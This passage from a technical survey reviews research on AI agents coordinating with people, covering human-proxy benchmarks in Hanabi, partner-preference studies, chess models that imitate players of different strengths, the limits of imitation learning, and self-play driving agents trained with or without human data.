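The same difficulty affects any benchmark that replaces people with models of people. Dizdarević and colleagues validated their proxies by pairing them with clones, checking their predictions of recorded moves, and comparing two statistics with the records: how much players knew about the cards they played and how often they gave hints. The statistics matched closely, but players using quite different codes could also produce similar statistics. In one game examined move by move, a pair of proxies followed the website's conventions on 88% of turns. These checks compare the proxies with recordings of people playing with each other, so they don't show whether the proxies respond to an unfamiliar agent as a person would, which is their purpose in the benchmark.

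Suppose two agents score J(π₁, P) and J(π₂, P) with a proxy P, and would score J(π₁, H) and J(π₂, H) with people. Let eᵢ = J(πᵢ, P) − J(πᵢ, H) be the proxy's error for agent i. Then

J(π₁, P) − J(π₂, P) = J(π₁, H) − J(π₂, H) + (e₁ − e₂).

The proxy can overestimate how well every agent plays with people and still rank the agents correctly, provided it overestimates them all by the same amount. The amounts probably differ when one agent has trained on data like the proxy's, as the Overcooked experiments with GAMMA suggested.

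The Hanabi proxies may be more dependable than real people. None of their training games had a score of zero, which implies that the data left out games lost to a third mistake. People on the same website do lose this way. In the 425 games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, counting such losses as zero lowers the average score from 20.3 to 18.5. If a proxy hardly ever loses this way, testing an agent with it can't show whether the agent would help a person avoid such losses.

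Two stand-ins for the same community can also give different results. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with both the challenge's proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot, a program written by Hanabi enthusiasts that follows the most basic level of the website's conventions. For several of the agents, a language model wrote a program to play the game, paired it with a copy of itself to test it, and revised it for up to two hours. The finished program then played without the language model.

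| Agent | With its own copy | With the proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.53 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Network guided by the second Astra program | 24.28 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

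Off-belief learning and the first Claude program do equally well with the proxies but very differently with the bot. A written guide to the conventions raised Claude's score with the bot by over 5 points but didn't help it with the proxies, even though they had learned from people who use those conventions. Perhaps the proxies are more forgiving than the people they imitate, or perhaps the bot applies the rules more rigidly than any person would. Only games with human partners could show whether the proxies or the bot better predicts how well a program plays with people.

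The agent in the last row has the best scores with both. It is a neural network that trains in self-play with an extra reward for choosing the same moves as Astra, a program written to follow a description of the conventions. Observationally augmented self-play uses the same idea but takes its example moves from records of people. With the bot as its partner, the agent scored slightly higher than two copies of the bot do together (21.05). If a community has written down its conventions, an agent may be able to learn them without copying anyone's games.

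The programs written without the guide weren't free of human influence either. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed the language models on the basic conventions, the models scored between 83% and 89%. The researchers caution that none of their results is evidence of effective coordination with people. Scores from the two papers also can't be compared directly, since off-belief learning scored 21.04 with the proxies in the original benchmark and 19.70 in theirs.

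Proxies are sometimes a good guide to how well an agent will work with people. Kang and colleagues' state-blocking method worked well in Overcooked with both proxies and people. Scores with people were generally lower than those between AI agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to participants' uneven experience with the game. Participants also bumped into the state-blocking agent less often and found working with it smoother, neither of which a proxy's score would have shown.

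### Which partners do people prefer?

People may dislike a partner that helps them score well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a strong program with hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. When paired with copies of themselves, the agents score about 24 and 23 points respectively, so the study comes close to holding skill fixed.

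Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because its training was designed for unfamiliar partners. Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.709), and people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork. Scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, whichever agent came first, so people were still learning. Their ratings of how well a game had gone were only weakly correlated with the score (r = 0.28).

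Siu and colleagues didn't measure how human-like either agent's moves were, so we can't conclude that people liked SmartBot because it plays more like a person. Its rules do come from human knowledge of the game, and partners can learn to understand its moves, but a partner can be easy to understand without being human-like.

Seeming human may not help much in itself. Fukushima and colleagues describe an earlier Hanabi study in which 41% of participants thought an agent designed to read unspoken meaning into hints was a person, while 24% thought so of a rival agent. According to Siu and colleagues, this difference was the only significant result the study reported from its survey.

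Preferences also depend on whether the partner seems to care about the person's interests. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied this in Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins. A player earns one point for collecting any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. They trained a selfish agent and one that also valued its partner's score, then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its actions with random ones. Across three experiments, 501 people played with these agents and rated how warm and how competent the agents seemed.

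In all three experiments, these ratings predicted people's preferences better than their scores did. In the first, scores accounted for about 36% of the variation in preferences and ratings for about 44%. In the second, where players could not lose points, scores accounted for 21% and ratings for 50%. In the third, people chose between playing another round with the same agent and playing alone, which is a better test of whether they would use it. In that experiment, scores accounted for 10% and ratings for 24%.

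Warmth explained which agents people preferred. Apparent competence made people like an agent slightly less in the first two experiments and had no significant effect on their choice in the third. One likely reason is that a selfish agent does more damage when it is competent. People preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one.

All the agents in Coins learned by self-play, so the study doesn't test whether people prefer human-like partners. It does show that a partner's motives can matter more to people than its results. Hanabi players share a score, so their interests in the game can't conflict. People must have disliked the Other-Play agent for some other reason, perhaps because they couldn't follow what it was doing.

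### Chess with a weaker teammate

In team chess, a strong partner can help by choosing positions its teammate can handle. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. In one of their games, a strong and a weak player share a side, and a coin toss before each turn decides which of them moves. In another, one teammate names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with a piece of that type.

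Suppose a sharp line of play wins 90% of the time if the next move is exactly right and 20% of the time otherwise. The strong player always finds that move, and the weak one finds it 30% of the time. A quieter line wins 70% of the time whoever moves next. If the strong player were playing alone, the sharp line would be better. But if a coin toss decides who moves next, the sharp line wins 90% of the time when the strong player moves and 41% when the weak one does, for an average of about 66%, so the team should choose the quieter line.

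Hamade and colleagues built chess agents that take a weaker teammate into account. In team games, these agents beat a leading chess engine that had an equally weak teammate, although they were worse than the engine at ordinary chess. The weak players were models of human play, not real people, so the proxy problem applies here too. The strong agents succeeded by anticipating what their teammate would do next rather than by playing as a person would. This also explains why a best response can be a better partner than a clone.

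### Predicting people's moves and partnering them

In the Hanabi challenge, agents that are more like people, as measured by how accurately they predict them, do not tend to be better partners. The rank correlation between prediction accuracy and score with the proxies is about −0.2 across the seven two-player agents with both measurements, and about −0.1 across the six three-player agents. This is too few agents to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results do show that measuring prediction accuracy is no substitute for testing an agent with a partner.

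One reason is that a prediction score counts every move equally, while a few moves decide the game. A two-player game of Hanabi lasts about 66 turns. If one turn in 50 is a failed play, and failures are independent, about 15% of games reach a third failure and score zero. Removing those failures would change at most 2% of the moves and barely affect how well the agent predicts people. The two-player proxies changed in roughly this way, becoming far more reliable than the clones they came from but slightly worse at predicting people. Prediction scores also leave out the unfamiliar situations in which clones tend to go wrong.

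Two of the least human-like agents suggest that matching people's moves more often does not always make an agent a better partner. The best response to a clone of the small public data set chose the same move as a person only 25% of the time, yet it averaged 19.41 points with the proxies. The agent trained from a clone without any penalty matched people 33% of the time but coordinated badly with the clone. The two agents were tested with different partners, so the comparison is loose, but a plausible explanation is that a good partner's moves have to make sense to the other player, even if that player might never have chosen them. The first agent had practised with a model that reacted to its moves somewhat as a person would. The second had practised only with itself, so its moves could take on meanings that no person would recognise.

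How closely agents match human moves is still useful evidence of how good they are as partners when they differ in little else. In the test of penalty weights, the two agents that predicted people worst were also the two that failed with the clone. Pairing those eight agents with real Hanabi players would be close to a clean test of whether playing like a person makes a better partner, because they share a starting point and a training method and differ only in penalty weight.

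## What happens when the people copied play badly

Recordings of human play include mistakes, and a clone learns to repeat whatever people did. The effect depends on how people went wrong. They may make *scattered slips*, where each person errs in a different way. They may make a *shared error*, where most people choose the same bad action even though each had a better one available. Or they may follow an *inefficient convention*, where everyone would be better off if they all switched together but nobody gains by changing alone.

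A model trained to imitate people can filter out their scattered mistakes without using the game's score. Correcting a mistake that the players share requires some information about which actions work. Replacing an inefficient convention requires that information too, along with the partner's cooperation.

### Scattered slips cancel out

Suppose that in some position 40% of people find the right move, and 15% choose each of four wrong moves. A clone that picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it has learned is right 40% of the time, just like the people, while a clone that always plays the most common move is right every time.

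Designers can choose anything between these extremes by setting a *temperature* T. The clone raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the clone in the example is right 64% of the time, and at 0.25 it is right 93% of the time.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a perfect clone of a mixed group can't outperform the group's best member without such an adjustment. If every member faces the same positions, the clone's expected reward in each position is the average of the members' rewards, and an average can't exceed the best member's result.

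Researchers trained three chess models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500 in games against the chess engine Stockfish, higher than any player in their training data. The third did not surpass the best players in its data.

Much of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. These results would fit weak players often moving sensibly and then losing through a blunder that most others at their level would have avoided.

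The Hanabi clone behind piKL3, which always chose its most likely move, also outscored the people it learned from. But it played with a copy of itself that shared all its habits, and two people from the same website may not play so alike. The difference in scores therefore probably overstates how much removing slips helps.

Variation isn't always error, though. In the earlier example where two players score only by choosing different tasks, people choose task A 70% of the time. A clone that does the same succeeds with a person in 42% of games. A clone that always chooses A, the most common choice, succeeds only in the 30% of games where the person chooses the other task.

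### Shared errors become permanent

Suppose 60% of people choose the same wrong move and 40% find the right one. A clone that samples from these probabilities is right 40% of the time, and one that always plays the most common move is never right. More recordings don't help, since they only give stronger evidence that most people choose the wrong move.

This may be why the third chess model gained so little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. In support, they found that moves varied less among players rated up to 1500 than in the two weaker groups. They could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

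Experiments with language models show that a model can be more accurate than the sources it copies if their errors are independent. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small model on text by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and were wrong at random about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. But the researchers point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so designers can't rely on the majority being right.

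A clone can still learn the right answer if the people who know it supply most of the data. Say a tenth of people are lawyers who understand some point of law, and everyone else holds the same mistaken belief about it. If everyone writes about it equally often, 10% of the text is right, but that rises to about 69% if the lawyers write about it 20 times as often as everyone else.

With two experts, a and b, let r be the reward each would earn on a question and g the share of the data on that question that each supplies. The clone's expected reward on the question is

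gₐrₐ + g_b r_b = (rₐ + r_b)/2 + (gₐ − g_b)(rₐ − r_b)/2.

To beat both experts overall, the clone must beat their average, so the last term has to be positive when averaged over all questions. This means that whoever knows more about a question has to supply more of the data on it. This is harder in a game, because players have to move on every turn and can't skip positions they don't understand. Strong players supply most of the data only in positions that weak players seldom reach.

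### Conventions that leave everyone worse off

The Stag Hunt shows a different problem. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, gathering plants earns 1 point, hunting the stag together earns each player 5, and hunting alone earns nothing. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns 5p on average, so it beats gathering only when p is above 1/5. Everyone hunting and everyone gathering are both equilibria.

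In a community where people hunt only 10% of the time, a clone that does the same earns 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95 points a round. An agent that best responds to an accurate model of these people always gathers, which earns 1. The clone copies the inefficient convention and the other agent adapts to it, and neither comes close to the 5 points each player could earn.

An agent that meets the same person repeatedly may be able to lead them to the better convention by hunting alone for a while. Suppose the person has seen 1 hunt in 10 rounds and expects the agent to hunt at the rate seen so far. After k lone hunts, the person's estimate is (1 + k)/(10 + k), which passes 1/5 after two rounds, enough to persuade them to hunt. The agent gives up 2 points over those two rounds, then earns 4 extra points in every later round. If the person has seen 10 hunts in 100 rounds, persuading them takes 13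 lone hunts, and the agent needs four rounds of joint hunting to make up the loss.

Leading can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. In a 20-round game, an agent that hunts alone for three rounds gives up 3 points. If the person then joins in for the other 17, the agent gains 68. The attempt therefore raises the agent's expected score if the person's chance of joining is above 3/68, or about 4%.

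It is hard to estimate from recordings how likely a person is to join an agent that keeps hunting. If the agent's model assumes that the person hunts 10% of the time whatever the agent does, the agent will learn from training against it that leading is pointless. A model that takes account of past rounds could learn how people respond to a persistent hunter, but only from examples of them doing so. Such examples are rare when players seldom hunt. If a player hunts 10% of the time, independently in each round, they will hunt in all three rounds of only one three-round run in a thousand.

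People sometimes adjust to a partner that doesn't change its behavior. In Overcooked, they learned to step aside for self-play agents that always took the same route. But stepping aside is safe, while someone who joins a hunt just as the agent gives up on it earns nothing and has good reason not to try again.

### Predicting chess moves, including the bad ones

Chess is a good place to measure how faithfully models copy poor play, because the website Lichess has recorded more than a billion games by players of known strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether weakening an engine makes it play more like a person. The researchers made 15 versions of the engine Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could look, then compared each version's choices with human moves. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of the human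 moves, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. An engine can therefore be as weak as a beginner but make different mistakes.

The Maia models came much closer. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine of them, each on 12 million games from a different 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1999. Each model was best at predicting the moves of players in or near its own band, with peak accuracies of about 51% to 53%. Like the engines, Maia predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, but it predicted large mistakes better than an engine trained by self-play did. Some of those mistakes must be errors that many players share, because learning from human games would hardly help to predict random slips.

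Later models take the players' ratings as an input, so one network can imitate every level. *Chessformer* compares several of them on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Model | Human moves predicted | Uses earlier moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020), nearest rating band | 51.6% | No |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% | No |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | Yes |
| Allie (2024), without search | 55.7% | Yes |
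| Allie, with search | 55.9% | Yes |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% | Yes |

Part of the progress came from giving Maia-3 the previous seven positions, which raised its accuracy substantially, probably because earlier positions reveal what a player is planning. No model can get close to 100%, because different people choose different moves in the same position. In the example where 40% of people find the right move, even a perfect model of the group would correctly predict only 40% of their moves.

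These accuracy figures leave out moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which can be close to random. McIlroy-Young and colleagues and the *Chessformer* researchers also excluded these moves from training. The models may therefore be poor guides to what people do under time pressure, when a partner who expects mistakes would help most. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) describes a chess model that takes instructions in ordinary language, including how strong a player to imitate. One version also learns from the remaining clock time and the delay before the previous move. In several tests, this version assigned more probability to the moves people actually played, though its top choice matched the human move slightly less often.

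### Copies of strong players are too weak

Allie learns one list of numbers, e_weak, to represent a rating of 500 and another, e_strong, to represent 3000. It describes a player rated k by

e(k) = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500.

A player rated 1750 is halfway between the two. This lets the model learn from players of nearby strength even when it has few games at a particular rating.

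Asking for a high rating doesn't guarantee play at that level. Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly several versions of Allie performed against people at either end of the scale:

| Version of Allie | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples moves at the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Always plays the likeliest move of a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
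| Adds the same amount of search to every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Searches more where people would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Sampling moves worked well against weak players but left Allie more than 350 rating points short against strong ones. Always choosing the most likely move recovered only about a third of that shortfall, so most of it didn't come from random slips. Adding search in positions where people would think longer removed the shortfall entirely, which suggests that the clone lacked calculation.

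The search raised the rate at which Allie matched human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9% over all levels, although the gain was larger for players rated above 2300. A clone without search can match strong players' moves nearly as often and still lose to them regularly if it makes mistakes in the positions that decide games. People who played Allie often complained about blunders late in the game, even though the model predicts human moves best at that stage. Many late moves may be easy to predict because there is only one sensible option, while a mistake on one of the harder moves can lose the game.

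Jacob and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in Maia. At low temperatures, the weakest models seemed to outplay the people they had learned from. Models trained on stronger players were better, but by much less than the players themselves were. In Go, clones trained on games by top experts and masters had not got beyond the middle expert ranks on online servers. So an agent that always makes its most likely move may be too strong to pass for a beginner and too weak to keep up with an expert.

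### How a model plays down to a level

A beginner who leaves a queen undefended has probably not noticed the threat. A model that imitates the beginner may make the same move for a different reason. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues investigated this in Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb* (2026). They used more than a million positions in which the model blunders when imitating its weakest players but finds the best move when imitating stronger ones.

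Researchers listed 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, and trained simple classifiers to detect each one from Maia-2's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating Maia-2 was imitating. The network still contained the information a strong player would need when it played like a weak one.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns that internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Without any retraining, amplifying activity related to the concept raised the share to 42.7%, while amplifying random activity raised it only to 16.3%.

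The researchers chose the positions because Maia-2 could find the best move at a higher rating, and they trained a separate final layer for each concept, so these figures don't measure how well the altered model would play a whole game. But they show that a model trained to imitate weak players can still represent what those players miss. This makes it easier to turn a clone of weak players into a stronger agent. It also means an agent can reproduce a beginner's moves without representing what the beginner knows, so its predictions could fail when the beginner learns something new.

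### When the agent can't do what the person does

So far, the main problem has been that people play worse than the agent could, but imitation can also fail when the agent is less capable than the person. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, gives an example. A person stacks blocks in 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. By many standard measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

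To see why, let the robot stack slowly with probability x and fail otherwise. Behaviour cloning tries to minimise

−0.95 log P(fast stack) − 0.05 log P(failure).

The robot can't stack quickly, so it can't improve the first term. It can improve the second by making failure more likely, and it does best when x is 0. The adversarial method described earlier gives the same result, because a slow stack always identifies the robot, while a collapse could have come from either the robot or the person.

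The designer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. This undermines a common argument for imitation as a safety measure, that an agent trained to copy its user will never do anything the user wouldn't do. To be useful here, the robot has to do something its user wouldn't.

One solution is to record people operating the robot by remote control, so that the demonstrations contain only movements it can make. But an agent can also lack the person's knowledge or ability to calculate. For example, a sacrifice in chess might win 60% of the time and lose otherwise, depending on details that a strong player can work out. If a win counts as 1 and declining the sacrifice scores 0.7 on average, the strong player, who sacrifices only when it works, averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

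A clone that can't work out the details learns only that strong players sacrifice 60% of the time. If it sacrifices at random at that rate, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64. If it always sacrifices, the most common choice, it scores 0.6. Declining every time would score 0.7, but the clone can't learn from the recordings to allow for its own limitations.

Designers could instead use a measure that treats a slow stack as nearly the same as a fast one, but they would have to decide which features of the behaviour matter, and that decision largely specifies the goal. Arbital recommends training the agent to maximise either a goal inferred from the person's behaviour or a judge's rating of how well the agent reproduced the intended behaviour. With the first option, designers again face the problem of telling people's goals from their errors.

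### The ceiling on more capable agents

If a person drops a block 5% of the time, behaviour cloning trains a robot to do the same, even if the robot never needs to drop one. Lowering the sampling temperature removes these failures, but it can't produce a better way of stacking that nobody demonstrated. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that their chess results show a model removing errors, not discovering solutions beyond those of human experts.

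People also improve with experience. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent couldn't learn to do this by imitating them. Suppose a model learns to imitate every game a self-play program plays on its way from beginner to master. To improve beyond that level, the model would have to reproduce the effect of more training, not just the style of the program's latest games.

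According to the post, a model could infer how the program was improving and extend the trend only if it could represent that pattern, and long-term learning is far outside what it can represent. A designer could add a procedure that keeps collecting data and retraining the model, but then the improvement would come from the procedure rather than from imitation.

An agent can be a useful partner without improving, so the argument doesn't rule out good partnership. The argument matters more when people's habits change. If a Hanabi club adopts a new convention, a clone trained on last year's games will keep using the old one until someone retrains it.

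### What it costs to correct poor play

Designers can filter out bad play before training, tell the model which skill level to imitate, or add search to correct its choices. Each method can make the agent act less like the person it will play with.

Filtering by result can correct some shared errors. If a designer keeps only won games, each move's share of the data becomes proportional to

τ(a) · P(win | a),

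where τ(a) is its original share. Suppose 60% of people choose a move that wins 20% of the time, and 40% choose one that wins 60% of the time. The better move then makes up two-thirds of the filtered data, so a clone that always plays the most common move now gets it right.

The same filter fails when success depends on the partner. In the Stag Hunt, keeping only the rounds that earned 5 points leaves only rounds in which both players hunted. A clone trained on those rounds always hunts. With people who hunt 10% of the time, it earns half a point a round on average, about half what a clone trained on all the rounds earns.

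Filtering by skill has a similar drawback, because strong players may use conventions that others don't know. In the piKL3 study, Hu and colleagues found that human experts did surprisingly badly when paired with a wide range of strangers. Filtering also leaves less data to learn from. About 10% of Lichess players are rated above 2000, so a designer who copied only them would discard most of the games.

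Telling the model what level to imitate keeps all the data and lets the designer match the agent to its partner. But a rating only measures how often somebody wins, so two people with the same rating can play and cooperate quite differently. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted Maia-2 to individual players. They first trained it on a varied set of people with long records, then began each new player's model from that of the most similar person in the set. With 20 games from the new player, accuracy at predicting their moves rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Earlier methods needed about 5,000 games for a similar gain, which would take a typical person around 1,000 hours to play.

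Search corrects errors that both filtering and skill levels leave in place, but it can also make the AI play less like people, and how much less depends heavily on the settings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that even a short search made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting people's moves. Jacob and colleagues later found settings that slightly improved its predictions, but for players rated around 1100, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 47.4% when the search relied less on the clone.

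A test on world champions produced a much larger loss of accuracy. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players. Adding a search of 100 simulations reduced the share of moves predicted correctly from 45.5% to 26.3%. Jacob and colleagues saw no such drop with a similar kind of search, so the cause may be this particular system rather than search itself.

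Sogliuzzo and colleagues also compared the models' overall mix of moves with the champions', using a measure that is 0 when two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Search reduced the difference from 0.141 to 0.101. The researchers warn that search may have spread the models' choices more evenly, which could lower the figure without bringing their style closer to the champions'. Even a real improvement in overall style might not help a partner, who has to respond to each move the agent makes.

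Search can't replace an inefficient convention if it assumes the partner will keep playing as people did in the recordings. In the Stag Hunt, it would compare 0.5 points for hunting with 1 point for gathering and recommend gathering every time. To recommend hunting, it would need to look several rounds ahead with a model of how people respond when somebody keeps hunting alone.

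## Driving and conversation

Driving and conversation are a harder test than games of whether imitating people helps. Games have a score and researchers can run them thousands of times, whereas traffic and conversation have no official score and depend on conventions that nobody has fully written down. People's interests also conflict more than they do in Hanabi. Every driver wants to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first.

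Two results on driving seem to contradict each other. In 2024, researchers found that half an hour of human data made self-play drivers collide far less often with recorded human traffic. In 2025, another team reported that self-play produced natural driving without any human recordings.

### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) address the problem that clones of human drivers crash. They trained a clone on 200 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recorded by self-driving cars. The clone chose the recorded action 97% to 99% of the time when shown the recorded situations. But a drive lasts 80 steps. If the clone had an independent 2% chance of error at each step, about 80% of drives would include at least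 one departure from what the person did.

Their method, HR-PPO, trains an agent by self-play to minimise

(1 − λ)·L + λ·KL(τ‖π),

where L is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, τ is the clone and λ is small (0.06 in the main comparison of human-likeness). The reward is 1 for reaching a set destination in time and 0 otherwise. The simulator removes any car that crashes or leaves the road. Nothing in the reward mentions lanes, speed or right of way, so the agent can learn those only from the clone or from what works in self-play.

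The researchers couldn't put people in the simulator. Instead, they let the agent drive one car while all the others repeated their recorded movements. These are the results on 10,000 new scenes:

| Agent | Other cars | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Copies of itself | 49.2% | 15.5% | 14.1% |
| Clone | Replayed people | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | Copies of itself | 85.7% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
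| Self-play | Replayed people | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| HR-PPO | Copies of itself | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| HR-PPO | Replayed people | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The paper's main figures for HR-PPO, a 93% success rate and a 3% collision rate, come from driving among copies of itself in the scenes it trained on. In new scenes with replayed human drivers, the penalty roughly halved the collision rate of self-play, but this only matched the clone's rate. The clone's rate also makes it look safer than it is, because a car that has already left the road can't hit anyone. HR-PPO's clear advantage over the clone is that it reaches its destination far more often.

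HR-PPO also drove more like the recorded people than plain self-play did. On the training scenes, its average distance from the human path was 0.54, compared with 1.32 for plain self-play and 0.31 for the clone. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and attributed the lower collision rate to more human-like driving and larger gaps between cars.

However, the replay test favours agents that drive like the recorded person, because the surrounding drivers were reacting to that person. An agent that repeats the person's movements exactly will have no more collisions than the person did, even if it cannot respond to changes. Suppose the recorded driver slowed down and a van pulled out in front. An agent that keeps its speed will hit the van, though in real traffic the van's driver would probably have waited. Some of plain self-play's 27% collision rate therefore reflects how far it strays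 from the recording rather than how badly it would coordinate with people who can react.

### A pinch of data and a much longer practice

Cornelisse, Vinitsky and others repeated the experiment in 2026 with a much faster simulator. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* describes agents that practised for the equivalent of about 63 years, with a reward that also subtracts a point for crashing or leaving the road. The results with replayed traffic look quite different:

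| Training | Human driving used | Collisions caused by the agent | Left the road | Reached destination safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

With thirty minutes of human data, the agent caused two-thirds fewer collisions, but it also left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The remaining collisions were less severe. The share with a change in speed above 15 mph, the threshold above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

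Agents trained by plain self-play went wrong mostly by rushing. They finished a scene in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the agents trained with the penalty. Reinforcement learning usually values later rewards slightly less, so agents hurry even when nobody has asked them to. The human data usefully corrected this, but it did so as much by correcting the reward as by teaching the agents a convention.

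More realistic driving was also not always safer. A standard realism score measures how probable the recorded driving is, given the range of behaviour an agent produces in the same scene. Plain self-play scored 0.680, self-play with 30 minutes of data scored 0.725, and the imitation model scored 0.755. The imitation model caused more than twice as many collisions as self-play with data.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a much stronger model of human driving as the anchor τ. Their agent pays a KL penalty and also earns a reward of α log τ(a) for each action a. For a single decision with value Q and penalty weight β, the best policy is then

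π(a) ∝ τ(a)^(1 + α/β)·exp(Q(a)/β).

The extra reward works like a lower temperature. If α equals β and two actions have the same value, an 80–20 split among people becomes 94–6. The agent learns to drive like a typical person, but with less variety than people show. In tests, realism rose from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741, while the best imitation model scored 0.766. Pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements during the main training runs, so some of the human influence may have come from them.

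### Natural driving with no recordings of people

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took self-play much further. They built Gigaflow, a simulator in which one neural network controls every road user, with up to 150 sharing a map. A training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors.

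The simulated road users vary randomly, which keeps the network from relying on well-behaved copies of itself. Each has its own size, destination and reward weights, and the others can't see its destination or weights. Some drive cautiously and others run red lights. Up to 5% sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. Like Fictitious Co-Play, the method prepares an agent for people by training it with many kinds of partner.

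The researchers tested one trained network on three benchmarks without further training. In CARLA, a simulator with scripted traffic, it completed 97% to 99% of its routes on average. In Waymax, the other cars follow the paths of recorded drivers, while a formula adjusts their speed to the car in front. Across 44,097 Waymax scenes, the network collided in 0.43% and left the road in 0.43%, compared with 4.59% and 1.11% for a clone that Waymax's creators had tested. It also covered 7% more distance than the recorded drivers. The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions and judged that the network had caused, and could have avoided, five of them.

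In a separate test, the agents drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. But every road user in that test was a copy of the same network with cautious settings, so the result shows that the agents drive safely around each other, but not whether they would around people.

The claim that Gigaflow's driving is natural rests partly on its realism score of 0.62. On the same measure, recorded human drivers score 0.72, the best imitation model in the comparison scores 0.66, and a policy that keeps every vehicle still scores 0.50. Gigaflow's score is therefore only about halfway between those of stationary vehicles and human drivers. The later studies use a different version of the measure. Gigaflow did worst on speed, as self-play did in the 2026 study.

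### What the map and the reward supply

Gigaflow uses no recordings of human driving, but its reward includes human conventions. The reward's nine terms cover reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, as well as stopping at red lights, braking and turning gently, not reversing, and keeping to the centre and direction of a lane.

The map marks which way each lane runs, so an agent that sees the map and is rewarded for facing along its lane learns which side of the road people drive on. Gigaflow also trains on mirror images of its maps, so the agent can't memorise one side and has to work it out from the lane directions. That helps explain how the same network can drive on the left in some cities and on the right in others.

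The two results contradict each other much less than they seem to. Cornelisse and Vinitsky put almost no information about traffic rules in the reward, so their agents had to get it from the human data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built the main rules into the map and the reward. Both methods depend on knowledge of how people drive, which comes from recordings in the first case and from engineers in the second.

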